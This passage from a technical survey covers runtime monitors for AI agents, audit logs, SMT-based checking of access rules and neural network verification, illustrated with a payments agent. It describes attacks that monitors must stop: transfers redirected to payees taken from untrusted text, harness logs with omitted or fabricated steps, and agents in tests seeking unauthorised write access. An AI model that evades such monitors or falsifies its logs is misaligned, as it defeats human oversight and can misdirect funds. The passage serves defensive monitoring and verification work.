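| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
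|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether can model every action. It excludes runs with background processes or database queries, which Tether can detect and block but can't yet analyse, and attacks that depend on meaning, such as a malicious change to code the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2 percent of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1 percent in LinuxArena can be judged only by reading the content. They also refined their policy on the benchmarks' own runs, so Tether would probably make more errors of both kinds in a new environment.

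Tether would be the wrong recorder for the payments agent. The system calls would show a connection to the bank, but the payee and amount are inside an encrypted request, and Tether so far decrypts such traffic only for the test servers that its developers emulated.

### Twelve fields

Wherever the recorder runs, someone must decide what to record in each event. Kekatos and colleagues found that public collections of agent runs lack most of what temporal rules need, and they propose a minimum set of twelve fields. The software around the agent has all of them available when it makes a call. The right-hand column applies them to the payments firm.

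| Field | What it makes checkable |
|---|---|
| timestamp | Whether the approval is less than an hour old (R2) |
| actor | Whether the manager gave the approval, and not the agent |
| tool | Whether the agent used a permitted tool |
| action | Whether the call sends money, whatever the tool's name |
| object | Whether the agent paid the invoice that the manager approved |
| recipient | Whether the money went to the approved payee (R2) |
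| source | Which message or tool result supplied the account number |
| approval_id | Whether an earlier transfer already used this approval |
| session_id | Which transfers count towards the session's total (R3) |
| state_before | Whether the invoice was still unpaid |
| state_after | Whether the transfer took effect and so needs a receipt (R4) |
| trust_domain | Whether the account number's source is one that outsiders can write to |

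The list has no field for the amount, which R1, R2 and R3 all need, and no sequence number to reveal missing records. The firm should add both. A field on the list can also stay empty. For example, approval_id will have no value if the agent's workflow never gives the manager a chance to respond to a proposed payment.

### Accepting values only from lookups

Provenance, the record of where a value in the trace came from, needs particular care, because history copied from untrusted text can mislead a monitor. The repair is to accept a value only from the answer to a lookup that the agent itself issued. Kekatos and colleagues write this as a definition of a known payee p, where t identifies the lookup:

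known(p) ↔ once (lookup(t) and next result(t, p))

"Next" refers to the event that follows. A payee is known if the agent at some point issued a lookup whose answer contained the payee.

The firm can now add a requirement that every transfer go to a known payee. In the afternoon's trace, Harbor Printing is a known payee because of event 1. The agent never looked up Delta Freight or Mill Supplies, so the monitor would stop both of those transfers. If the agent issues several lookups at once, an answer may not be the next event after its call, so the recorder should give each call an identifier and use it to match answers to calls.

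On recorded banking and office runs, this rule stopped every evasion that Kekatos and colleagues tried, without changing the number of attacks detected or false alarms. On runs without an adversary, it gave the same verdicts as a looser rule that accepted values from elsewhere, so ordinary testing would not have shown that the looser rule was unsound. The stricter rule doesn't help if somebody has compromised the directory that the agent queries. Partly for that reason, a firm might also want explicit confirmation of every new payee, which Kekatos and colleagues propose but could not test on the existing data.

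### Records for auditors

A monitor uses its evidence during the run, but an auditor may need the same evidence a year later and has to get it from a firm with an interest in the outcome.

The usual safeguard is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that changes if the data changes. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, row n of the log has the hash

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, n, contents of row n)

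where SHA-256 is a standard hash function. Editing an old row changes its hash, which no longer matches the value stored in the next row. An auditor recomputes the chain from the beginning and finds the first break. The row hashes cover digests of the sensitive contents, so the firm can later erase personal data without breaking the chain.

Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute every hash, so the operator should regularly deposit the latest hash with an outside party. Computing the hashes with a secret key also helps. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that verification caught all 500 attempts to alter a log protected by keyed hashes, including deletions, reorderings and forged entries. That result assumes the attacker doesn't have the key, but an operator may well have it.

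*PolicyLLM*, a paper from 2026, describes a system that turns a written policy into decision graphs, validates them with the SMT solver Z3, applies them to a language model's outputs and logs every decision in a hash chain. On a compliance benchmark, the system reached a recall of 0.72 and a precision of 0.77, the best of ten methods. Some of its decisions are therefore wrong, and the hash chain preserves them along with the correct ones.

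Signatures record who vouched for a fact. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), each log entry includes a signed receipt, and an outsider can check the signatures and re-evaluate the policy on the recorded inputs. This establishes that the decision followed from those inputs, but the inputs could still be false.

None of these techniques establishes that the log is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) lists completeness as an explicit non-goal, and *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) claims only that a hash can support a proof of existence and integrity, not of authorship, authorisation or truth. Zhao illustrates the problem with an invented case in which a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's signed, hash-chained log passes verification but contains only three emails with attachments, while the mail gateway's log contains four.

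Only a second record, kept by a different writer, revealed the fourth email. *Hearsay* (2026) builds such a record for the harness, the software that runs an agent. A separate process logs every request the harness sends to the model and every reply. A program then compares this outside log with the harness's own record. Steps that appear only in the outside log were omitted by the harness, and steps that appear only in the harness's record were fabricated or rewritten. According to Zhao, a hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while comparison with the outside log flagged all 28.

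Besides the agent's own log, the payments firm can use the bank's statement, which lists transfers, and the server where the manager signs in, which can record approvals. An approval that appears only in the agent's log is weak evidence for R2. But if the approval server has lost an hour of records, an auditor shouldn't report the transfers in that hour as violations. Zhao's verdict for such a case is "undecidable", along with the name of the missing record. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which will apply to the first group of high-risk systems from December 2027, requires these systems to allow automatic logging, but it doesn't specify which records would prove or disprove a particular claim.

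### Facts that are only probable

The agent either called `transfer` or it didn't, but whether a file contains personal data is often a classifier's estimate, expressed as a probability. The bank rule in the previous section immediately compared such an estimate with a threshold.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) shows that applying a threshold to each of a classifier's probabilities before checking a rule discards information the check needs. In one example, a rule forbids sending out text that draws on confidential messages. The text draws on two messages, and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 of being confidential. With a threshold of 0.5, both count as not confidential and the text goes out. But the probability that at least one is confidential is 0.59 if the two are independent, and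 it could be as high as 0.70 if they are not.

Their method keeps the probabilities and computes the worst case at the end. Suppose an agent redacts `a.txt`, merges the result with `b.txt` and sends the merged file to an outside company. The first file is sensitive with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. The merged file is sensitive if `a.txt` was sensitive and the redaction failed, or if `b.txt` was sensitive. If all three facts are independent, the calculation is:

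0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272

But the tool may fail exactly when `a.txt` is sensitive, which raises the first figure to 0.1. If `b.txt` is sensitive only on other occasions, the two risks never overlap and the total is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A company that blocks at 30 percent would send the file if it assumed independence but hold it if it used this total. Assuming independence is even worse when an agent runs the same redaction tool twice. The calculated failure rate is then 0.01, but a tool that missed a number the first time will probably miss it again.

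Calculating the exact worst-case risk requires checking every combination of facts, and n yes-or-no facts have 2ⁿ combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use semidefinite programming to compute an upper bound from the facts taken singly and in pairs. The bound may be higher than the exact worst-case risk, but it is never lower. On two sets of agent runs, the method took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average and blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk was over the limit. The researchers drew the classifier's probabilities at random and measured how well the method agreed with the exact calculation, but they did not measure how many leaks it prevented.

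Over a long run with many merged files, the bound can rise to 1, and the monitor then blocks everything. The method also assumes that an attacker can't raise the classifier's error rate, which is a strong assumption because the classifier reads text the attacker may have written.

A probability also leaves out how much evidence there is behind it. Herd, Kelly and Stolle, in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, give each fact three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After r observations for the fact and s against it, a common setting gives

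belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With no observations, the uncertainty is 1. With four observations for and four against, belief and disbelief are both 0.4 and the uncertainty is 0.2. If the starting odds are even, both cases give a probability of 0.5, but in the first case it makes sense to wait for more evidence.

In this logic, "always" and "eventually" combine observations over time, and thresholds turn the result into a verdict. For example, a monitor might treat "always p" as refuted once disbelief is high and uncertainty is low. Whoever writes the specification chooses how to combine observations. Adding them up suits independent observations, while a form of averaging is better for repeated observations of the same thing.

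Herd and colleagues consider lasting conditions such as "there is an obstacle ahead", where every camera frame is further evidence about the same obstacle. Their approach fits a rule such as "no receipt contains personal data" much less well. If each receipt counts as one observation, 97 clean receipts and one leak give a disbelief of 0.01, and the monitor would still treat the rule as kept. When a single event can break a rule, the monitor should judge each event separately.

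## Proving properties of a rule set before deployment

An engineer can examine the payment server's rule set before deployment because it is a fixed text, whereas a log exists only once the agent runs. The method is the same one that exposed the exception for standing suppliers. The engineer gives a solver the rules together with the negation of the property, and a result of "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds in every case the rules allow.

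### R1 as a solver script

Suppose the server permits a transfer if the amount is at most 2,500 dollars or the requester's role is manager. In SMT-LIB, the solvers' common language, the check of R1 looks like this:

```
(set-option :produce-models true)
(set-logic ALL)
(declare-const amount Int)
(declare-const role String)

(define-fun permitted () Bool      ; the server's rule
  (or (<= amount 2500) (= role "manager")))

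(assert permitted)                 ; the server allows the transfer
(assert (> amount 2500))           ; the transfer breaks R1
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

SMT-LIB puts each operator before its arguments, so `(<= amount 2500)` means "amount ≤ 2500". A semicolon starts a comment. The script declares `amount` and `role` without giving them values, so the solver can assign any whole number to the first and any text to the second. It returns `sat` and an example in which a manager sends 2,501 dollars. It might return a different amount above 2,500, which would work just as well. The engineer can send this request to a test server and see that it is accepted.

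The engineer corrects the rule by deleting the exception for managers, leaving `(<= amount 2500)`. The solver now returns `unsat`, which proves R1 for this rule.

An engineer might instead change `or` to `and`. The answer would again be `unsat`, but the server would then refuse every transfer that doesn't come from a manager, including all of the agent's. So the engineer also needs to check that the rules still allow ordinary payments, by asserting that the agent requests one of 1,900 dollars and that the server permits it. The answer should be `sat`. AWS runs a check of this kind with Zelkova, its tool for analysing customers' access rules. When a customer signs up for GuardDuty, a threat-detection service, Zelkova checks that the customer's rules grant the permissions the service needs, according to *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* by Backes, Bolignano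 and colleagues.

It also helps to look for odd requests that the rules permit. `Int` includes negative numbers, so the corrected rule permits a transfer of −500 dollars. If the bank's software accepts this transfer, the session's total drops by 500 and the agent can send 500 dollars more than R3 was meant to allow, while R1 remains true throughout. The rule also needs `(> amount 0)`.

### How the solver searches

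The solver starts by replacing each comparison with a letter. For the faulty rule, let A stand for "amount ≤ 2500", B for "role = manager" and C for "amount > 2500". The script then says (A or B) and C, and the search goes like this:

1. A Boolean search looks for a combination of true and false that makes the formula true. C has to be true. The search guesses that A is true as well.
2. It passes the guess to theory solvers, which are specialised procedures for arithmetic, strings and so on. The arithmetic solver receives "amount ≤ 2500" and "amount > 2500", rejects the combination, and returns those two comparisons as the reason.
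3. The solver adds the reason to the formula as a new condition, not (A and C). This is called learning.
4. The Boolean search backs up. C is true, so A must be false, so B must be true.
5. The arithmetic solver accepts "amount > 2500" and suggests 2,501. The string solver accepts "manager". The answer is "satisfiable".

With the corrected rule, the formula is just A and C. The arithmetic solver rejects the only combination there is, so the answer is "unsatisfiable". (A real solver would notice at once that C is the opposite of A. Separate letters make the steps easier to follow.)

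Learning makes large rule sets manageable. If the rules contain forty other yes-or-no conditions, A and C are both true in 2⁴⁰ combinations (more than a trillion). The one learned condition lets the search skip all of them.

### What an edit changes

A firm will probably edit its rules far more often than it rethinks its requirements, and most questions about an edit are comparisons. Write old(x) and new(x) for "the old rule set permits x" and "the new rule set permits x", where x is everything the rules can read about a request, such as the caller, the tool and the amount. The standard questions then become formulas that the solver tries to satisfy:

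| Question | Formula | Hoped-for answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new rule set allow anything the old one refused? | new(x) and not old(x) | unsatisfiable |
| Do the two rule sets differ at all? | new(x) ≠ old(x) | unsatisfiable |
| Can this rule ever apply? | condition(x) | satisfiable |
| Does this permission add anything to the others? | permission(x) and no other permission(x) | satisfiable |
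| Do the prohibitions leave this permission any effect? | permission(x) and no prohibition(x) | satisfiable |

Depending on the property being checked, the desired solver result may be "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". A test script that counts every "unsatisfiable" as a pass would therefore pass a rule that can never apply.

The effect of editing a rule is hard to judge by eye. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes an agent that can give bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 units, unless the order contains limited-edition products. An edit then adds a condition so that the exception covers only limited-edition orders of more than 200 units. The new rule allows more discounts because it narrows the exception, even though the added condition makes it look stricter. For example, an order for 73 limited-edition items, which the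 old rule refused, now qualifies for the discount. Cedar Analysis, AWS's open-source tool for analyzing Cedar rules, labels the change "more permissive".

A rule change can also block access that should be allowed. In AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, a developer splits one rule of a photo-sharing app into three to make it more readable. The original rule let owners see all their own photos and let everybody see public image files. The new version has a permission for owners, a permission for image files, and a prohibition on private files. Cedar Analysis reports that the new version is less permissive. The prohibition overrides the owners' permission, so they can no longer open their own private photos.

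Google released a similar verifier in August 2026 for the Common Expression Language (CEL), which engineers use to write rules such as those governing what may run on a cluster of servers. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an AI agent simplifies the rule "production and port 80, or production and port 443" to "production and port 80 or port 443". CEL applies "and" before "or", so the new rule also allows port 443 outside production. The verifier uses the solver Z3 to compare the two rules and returns that case.

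Access rules also depend on data outside the request, such as a list of who belongs to which team. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that the solver searches for a request and a set of such data on which the two rule sets disagree. If it finds none, the rule sets are equivalent even if the team list later changes, which a test against the current list can't show.

Comparison matters more when the agent asks for new permissions. NVIDIA's OpenShell runs agents in sandboxes, isolated environments with their own rules about files, networks and credentials. NVIDIA lists a "policy prover" among OpenShell's parts, which verifies the permissions that a set of rules grants. The prover also runs on Z3. It looks for ways that data could leave the sandbox and ways that the agent could write where it should only read. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026)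 introduces the prover with a containment query, the question in the first row of the table, and applies the prover to permission changes in long-running agents, where human review fails.

NVIDIA tested OpenShell against agents that tried to get write access to a protected code repository, in ten 30-minute sessions and two two-hour sessions. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports that an AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one malformed proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting rules before they took effect, and nothing reached the repository. This is encouraging for the use of a second check behind a language model, but it is weak evidence for the prover in particular, because the report credits OpenShell as a whole and a malformed proposal may fail for reasons unrelated to logic.

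### Faults inside one rule set

The checks in the lower rows of the table need only one version of the rule set. Cedar Analysis uses them to look for permissions that can never apply, that another permission already covers, or that a prohibition completely overrides. It also looks for kinds of request that the whole rule set denies.

AWS's examples for agents are mistakes that a person or a language model could make. One rule allows refunds if the customer's tier is "Gold" and "Platinum", where the author meant "or", so it permits nothing. Another allows a discount if the quantity is at least 100, or below 100, or the customer is Platinum, so it permits every request. In a third example, one rule allows Gold customers refunds under 100 dollars, but another forbids refunds under 500 dollars to Gold and Platinum customers, so the first rule never takes effect. The two rules are separated in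 the file, and each makes sense on its own.

People write exceptions by overlapping a permission with a prohibition, so overlap alone isn't an error. The check in the last row of the table is therefore whether any of the permission remains in effect. When a developer attaches rules to AWS's gateway for agents, AWS runs this analysis on the whole set, and if it finds an error, the operation fails with a description of the problem. The analysis covers one request at a time, so it can't check rules about order, such as R2.

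### Requirements written as rules

An engineer can also write the requirement in the rule language and compare it with the real rules, as Zelkova does. If a university wants its files read only from its own network, its administrator writes a rule set that allows reading from that network and allows every action other than reading from anywhere. This rule set is an upper bound on what the real rules should allow, and the solver checks whether they ever allow a request that the bound does not. Any such request must be a read from outside the network, because the bound allows everything else. The administrator doesn't have to learn a formal logic, and the same comparison engine checks every requirement.

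Backes and colleagues show what such a check can catch with a small example, a course folder whose rules let everybody read everything, except that students can't read the exam answers. So a stranger who is not a student can read the answers and the class roster.

In a subtler case, a message queue should accept messages from only one source. AWS's rule language has an operator that means "all values of the source must equal this one". A request that names no source satisfies this condition vacuously, so anybody can write to the queue. The faulty and safe versions differ by a single prefix, so a reader who searches the file for suspicious wildcards would probably judge them the same.

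Google's verifier lets an author state assumptions and a conclusion. In its example, the assumptions are that a request has no approval and that the requester is not an administrator, and the conclusion is that the server refuses the request. The rules admit any privileged program bound for production before checking for approval, so the solver returns a counterexample in which someone who belongs to no group requests an unapproved privileged program in production. For the payments firm, the assumption would be "amount > 2500" and the conclusion "refused", as in the script for R1.

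AWS and Google built most of these examples to explain their tools, and their announcements don't include a count of the faults found in customers' real rules. But by 2018 Zelkova was answering between a few million and tens of millions of queries a day. It put the "public" label on storage folders in AWS's console, and AWS's security team used it to scan internal accounts and open a ticket for each violation.

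The conference talk *Stop Guessing and Start Proving* rebuilds a simplified Zelkova but argues that Zelkova's formal guarantees are likely unnecessary for access rules. That may be right for the payments firm's four requirements, since a careful colleague with a list of test requests would have caught the manager exception. But the colleague would have to repeat the tests after every edit, while the solver can recheck the rules in about a tenth of a second.

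### How long a proof takes

Zelkova answered 99 percent of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds, including the time to read and translate the rules. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) rewrote the rules of three sample applications and used the solver cvc5 to check whether anything had changed. Translation and solving together took between about 45 and 134 milliseconds.

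The rewriting converts between a rule that lists two actions and two rules that name one action each. It is a good test because it looks too obvious to check. The two forms give the same results until someone defines a new action as a special case of one of the two, which the list covers but the separate rules don't. The solver took slightly longer on the versions with this planted fault than on the correct ones, partly because it had one more action to check.

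People wrote these rule sets for access control, in languages whose designers left out the features that make solving hard. For example, the AWS access language can compare numbers but can't add them, and Cedar has no loops. SMT-LIB doesn't leave those features out, so a firm that writes its own rules directly in it can end up with rules that are hard to solve.

### Where solvers give up

Quantifiers, meaning "for every" and "there exists", cause much of the trouble. The formula for R1 began with "for every p and a", but the script contained no quantifier. It checked whether a single undetermined amount could break the rule. No amount could, so the rule held for every amount. This method works for the property that the engineer negates, but not for background facts that the solver has to assume.

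In Cedar, a team can belong to another team, and a plain translation into SMT lets the solver produce two teams that each belong to the other. Cutler and colleagues give the condition "team A is in team B and team B is in team A". No properly built hierarchy can satisfy it, but the solver can, so it raises a false alarm. Such cases could be excluded by adding the rules that no team belongs to itself and that a team inside a second team also belongs to any team containing the second. However, these rules apply to infinitely many possible teams, so the solver has to choose which teams to apply them to and may never finish, and no algorithm can settle every case with quantifiers of this kind.

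Cutler and colleagues noticed that any given rule can refer to only a finite number of teams and users, so it is enough to state the facts for those. If a rule refers to A and B, the facts are that neither belongs to itself and that, if A is in B, everything above B is also above A. The resulting formula has no quantifiers, and they proved that it is unsatisfiable exactly when the two rule sets agree on every properly formed input.

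Nonlinear arithmetic, where unknowns multiply each other, is another obstacle. Suppose the firm starts to pay foreign suppliers and writes the cap as amount × rate ≤ 2500. If the rate is a fixed number, the inequality is linear and easy to solve. If the rate is also unknown, the problem is much harder. For whole numbers, mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide all such equations. For real numbers an algorithm exists, but its running time grows so fast that it is often impractical. The firm can avoid the problem by having the server convert the amount to dollars first and writing the rule about the result, although the proof then doesn't cover the conversion.

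Text with wildcards can be hard for solvers to reason about. Backes and colleagues asked whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`, where the star stands for any run of characters. A person can see that none does, because the first pattern is the second with one more "b" required. Neither Z3 nor CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, solved it. The team also found that a small change in how they wrote a formula could make a solver run forever on a question it had previously settled quickly. AWS built its own extension of Z3 for such patterns, and Zelkova runs all three solvers in parallel and uses the first answer. The extension was fastest on only 525 of a million satisfiable questions and on none of a million unsatisfiable ones, but it often returned an answer where the others would never have finished.

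Some properties are hard to check because they concern many requests at once. Zelkova classifies a rule set as public if, among other things, it admits more than a certain number of internet addresses. The solver looks for one request at a time, and D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues report in *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (2024) that the count is difficult to express in a form that every solver in Zelkova's collection supports.

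Zelkova returns "unknown" when a solver runs out of time or the rules contain something the tool can't translate. Google's verifier similarly returns "Inconclusive" for a possible violation that depends on a custom function it can't interpret. Google says this avoids false alarms that would stop a release. That is convenient for developers, but if the release goes ahead, unproved rules go live. For a payment server, an "unknown" result should block the release until somebody simplifies the rule, raises the time limit or reviews the case by hand.

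Google's tool also limits how deeply it compares nested lists, to keep the solver from looping. Users can set the limit. Backes and colleagues object to such a limit in an earlier analyser of access rules, because a bounded search misses any difference beyond the bound and so makes the analysis unsound. None of R1 to R4 involves nested lists, so the limit doesn't affect the payments firm, but anyone who relies on "Verified" for deeper data should know what depth it covers.

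### When the solver is wrong

Solvers are large programs with bugs. Researchers have found hundreds of bugs in Z3 and CVC4 by generating random formulas with known answers. Most are crashes, but in some cases the solver returned "unsatisfiable" for a satisfiable formula. For the payments firm, such an error would produce a false proof of R1 for a rule set that allows a 9,000-dollar transfer.

A "satisfiable" answer is easier to check than an "unsatisfiable" one because it comes with a concrete request on which the engineer can evaluate the rules. An "unsatisfiable" answer gives the engineer nothing to check unless the solver also writes down its proof. Running several solvers guards against a wrong answer only if the engineer waits for all of them and compares their results. Zelkova takes the first answer it receives, so it would accept a wrong one that arrived first.

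To see what a written proof contains, suppose the server caps the amount plus the bank's fee at 2,500 dollars, and the fee is never negative. A violation of R1 would need an amount above 2,500. The solver's proof that this is impossible can be a sum:

amount + fee ≤ 2500

−fee ≤ 0

−amount < −2500

Added together: 0 < 0

The solver had to work out which inequalities to combine, but a checker only has to add them up and confirm that the result, zero is less than zero, is false. For real numbers, every contradictory set of linear inequalities has a certificate like this, sometimes with a multiplier in front of each line. A full proof contains many such pieces, one for each lemma the solver learned, together with the Boolean steps that join them. cvc5 can write its proofs in a format that a separate program, Carcara, checks. The checker is far smaller than the solver, and it rejects a false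 proof even if a bug in the solver's search produced it. Writing the proof slows the solver down, though, proofs can be very long, and some steps, particularly about strings, may have no detailed rule for the checker to apply.

A checked proof covers only the formula given to the solver, so the result can still be wrong if the rules were translated into that formula incorrectly. Cedar's translation has been verified more thoroughly than most. Cutler and colleagues proved on paper in 2024 that it is correct, and AWS has since published a proof in Lean. So if the solver is sound, the analysis finds every violation and reports no false ones.

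The proof concerns a model of Cedar written in Lean, but a separate engine written in Rust decides real requests. AWS therefore claims slightly too much when it concludes that the results exactly match how the rules will behave in production. Cutler and colleagues compare the model and the engine on large numbers of random inputs. This and related random testing had found nearly two dozen bugs by 2024, which suggests that the testing is effective and should continue.

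### A hypothesis about solving time

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Lance Fortnow discussed the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* on the blog Computational Complexity (2026). The 3-SAT problem asks whether a list of conditions can all be true when each joins three yes-or-no statements with "or". The hypothesis was that, in the worst case, the time needed to solve it grows exponentially with the number of statements. The Boolean search inside an SMT solver faces problems of this kind, so it may seem that solvers should soon get faster.

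The new algorithm is unlikely to help in practice soon. Aaronson (2026) gives its running time as roughly exp(n/√log n) for n statements, which is about 10¹⁶⁵ steps when n is 1,000, ignoring constants. Existing solvers handle many formulas with far more statements than that, because formulas from real rules have structure that the solvers' learning exploits, and the worst case is rare. Ryan Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis, told AFP in *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that the result is still theoretical but opens the possibility of much more efficient computing. The algorithm also counts satisfying assignments, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, so it might eventually help with questions like Zelkova's count of addresses.

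People can no longer cite the hypothesis as a reason why a much better worst-case algorithm for 3-SAT can't exist. Proofs that solvers have already produced remain valid because they never relied on it. The refutation also doesn't help with statements that contain "for every team" or multiply an unknown amount by an unknown rate, because no algorithm settles every such case, however long it runs.

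## Proving properties of a neural network itself

The proofs about the payment server hold whatever the agent proposes, because they don't rely on any facts about the language model behind it. That model is a neural network, a long calculation that turns an input into an output using fixed numbers called weights. This calculation can be written as a formula, so an engineer can in principle use a solver to check whether any input leads to a bad output.

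### One unit in a solver

Most of a neural network's calculation is multiplying by weights and adding the results, which solvers handle easily. According to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), the main difficulty is the activation functions that the network applies to these sums. One of the simplest, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

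Here is a network with a single ReLU, where x can be any number between 0 and 1:

h = max(0, 2x − 1)

y = 1 − h

The solver needs one case split for the unit:

(2x − 1 ≤ 0 and h = 0) or (2x − 1 > 0 and h = 2x − 1)

To prove that y is never negative, the engineer adds the negation, y < 0. In the first case h is 0, so y is 1. In the second case y equals 2 − 2x, which is negative only if x is greater than 1, but x can't exceed 1. Neither case allows y < 0, so the answer is "unsatisfiable" and the property holds.

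The property "y is at least 0.5" fails because its negation, y < 0.5, can be satisfied in the second case, where 2 − 2x is below 0.5 for every x above 0.75. The solver might return x = 1, for which y is 0.

### Avoiding the splits

Each unit is either on or off, so a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations. With 300 units, that is about 10⁹⁰.

No known method avoids this growth for every network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of test problems that show why. Each is a 3-SAT problem turned into a ReLU network, so that some input to the network produces the forbidden output exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

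Many networks are easier to verify than the worst case, and bound propagation uses this by calculating the range of values each quantity can take. In the example, x lies between 0 and 1, so 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, h between 0 and 1, and y between 0 and 1. This proves that y is never negative without splitting into cases. If the engineer asks only about x between 0 and 0.4, 2x − 1 is always negative, so the unit is always off and the verifier can replace h with 0.

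Ranges lose the connection between quantities, though. Here x + y is at least 1, but the ranges prove only that x and y are each at least 0. Stronger tools therefore carry linear bounds through the network. Over the range from −1 to 1, the ReLU lies on or below the straight line that joins its endpoints. For this unit, that line gives h ≤ x, so y ≥ 1 − x. This proves x + y ≥ 1, again without a split.

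When the bounds are too loose, branch-and-bound divides the problem in two and calculates new bounds for each part. It can divide the range of an input or treat a unit's on and off states as separate cases. For the property "y is at least 0.5", dividing at x = 0.5 settles the lower half at once, because y is 1 there, and the search continues only in the upper half, where it finds the violation. The method saves work by not dividing settled parts further. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an addition to the verifier α,β-CROWN that also discards the settled portion of an unsettled part. On one family of controller-stability problems, this addition cut the running time by more than half.

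### From Reluplex to the present

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made SMT solvers practical for such networks. It extends simplex, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, Reluplex lets the recorded input and output of a ReLU be temporarily inconsistent and repairs them as the search proceeds. It splits a unit into cases only as a last resort, and often doesn't need to.

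Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove safety properties of a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The prototype consists of 45 networks with 300 units each. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five possible advisories, such as a left turn. One property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. These networks were about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle, but the checks took from seconds to days, and some didn't finish.

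The same networks are now an easy benchmark. At VNN-COMP 2026, an annual competition between verifiers, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, did not compete, though its team contributed one of the test sets.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. In the main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on six of the test sets show how much depends on the kind of problem:

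| Network | Parameters | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The controller keeps a simulated drone stable | 80 of 80 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a region gets the same label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Scores or advice obey a rule over a range of situations | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Slight changes to an image keep its label | 123 of 200 |
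| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Slight changes to an image keep its label | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to selected pixels, or to all of them, keep the label | 18 of 18 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has almost 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but α,β-CROWN settled all of VGG16's problems. Transformers, the type of network used in language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The comparison also exaggerates the gap, because the transformer test excluded images that a simple method could settle.

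Most of the image properties are modest. A proof shows that the label of one image stays the same when each pixel changes by up to, say, 1/255 of the brightness scale. It doesn't cover other images or a change of camera angle. Developers can train a network so that such proofs succeed more often, but this makes the network much less accurate. One classifier described by Ladner and colleagues labels 83.5 percent of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the label was both correct and stable for 66.0 percent. For a classifier of the same design, trained for a permitted change four times as large and tested with it, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 percent.

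The verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers recorded 94 answers from NeuralSAT that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from α,β-CROWN. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. Under the rules, a reported proof counts as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample, and the problems' designers had already removed most images for which an attack could find one, so ACT's perfect score is weak evidence that its proofs are correct. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came second overall with no recorded errors. This is impressive, but it strengthens the case for proofs that a small independent program can check. The competition doesn't yet require such proofs, though the organisers name requiring them as a longer-term goal.

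### When the deployed network rounds differently

Even a correct proof may be about a slightly different network from the one that runs. Many verifiers reason about real numbers, but a computer stores each number with limited precision and rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In common 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1.

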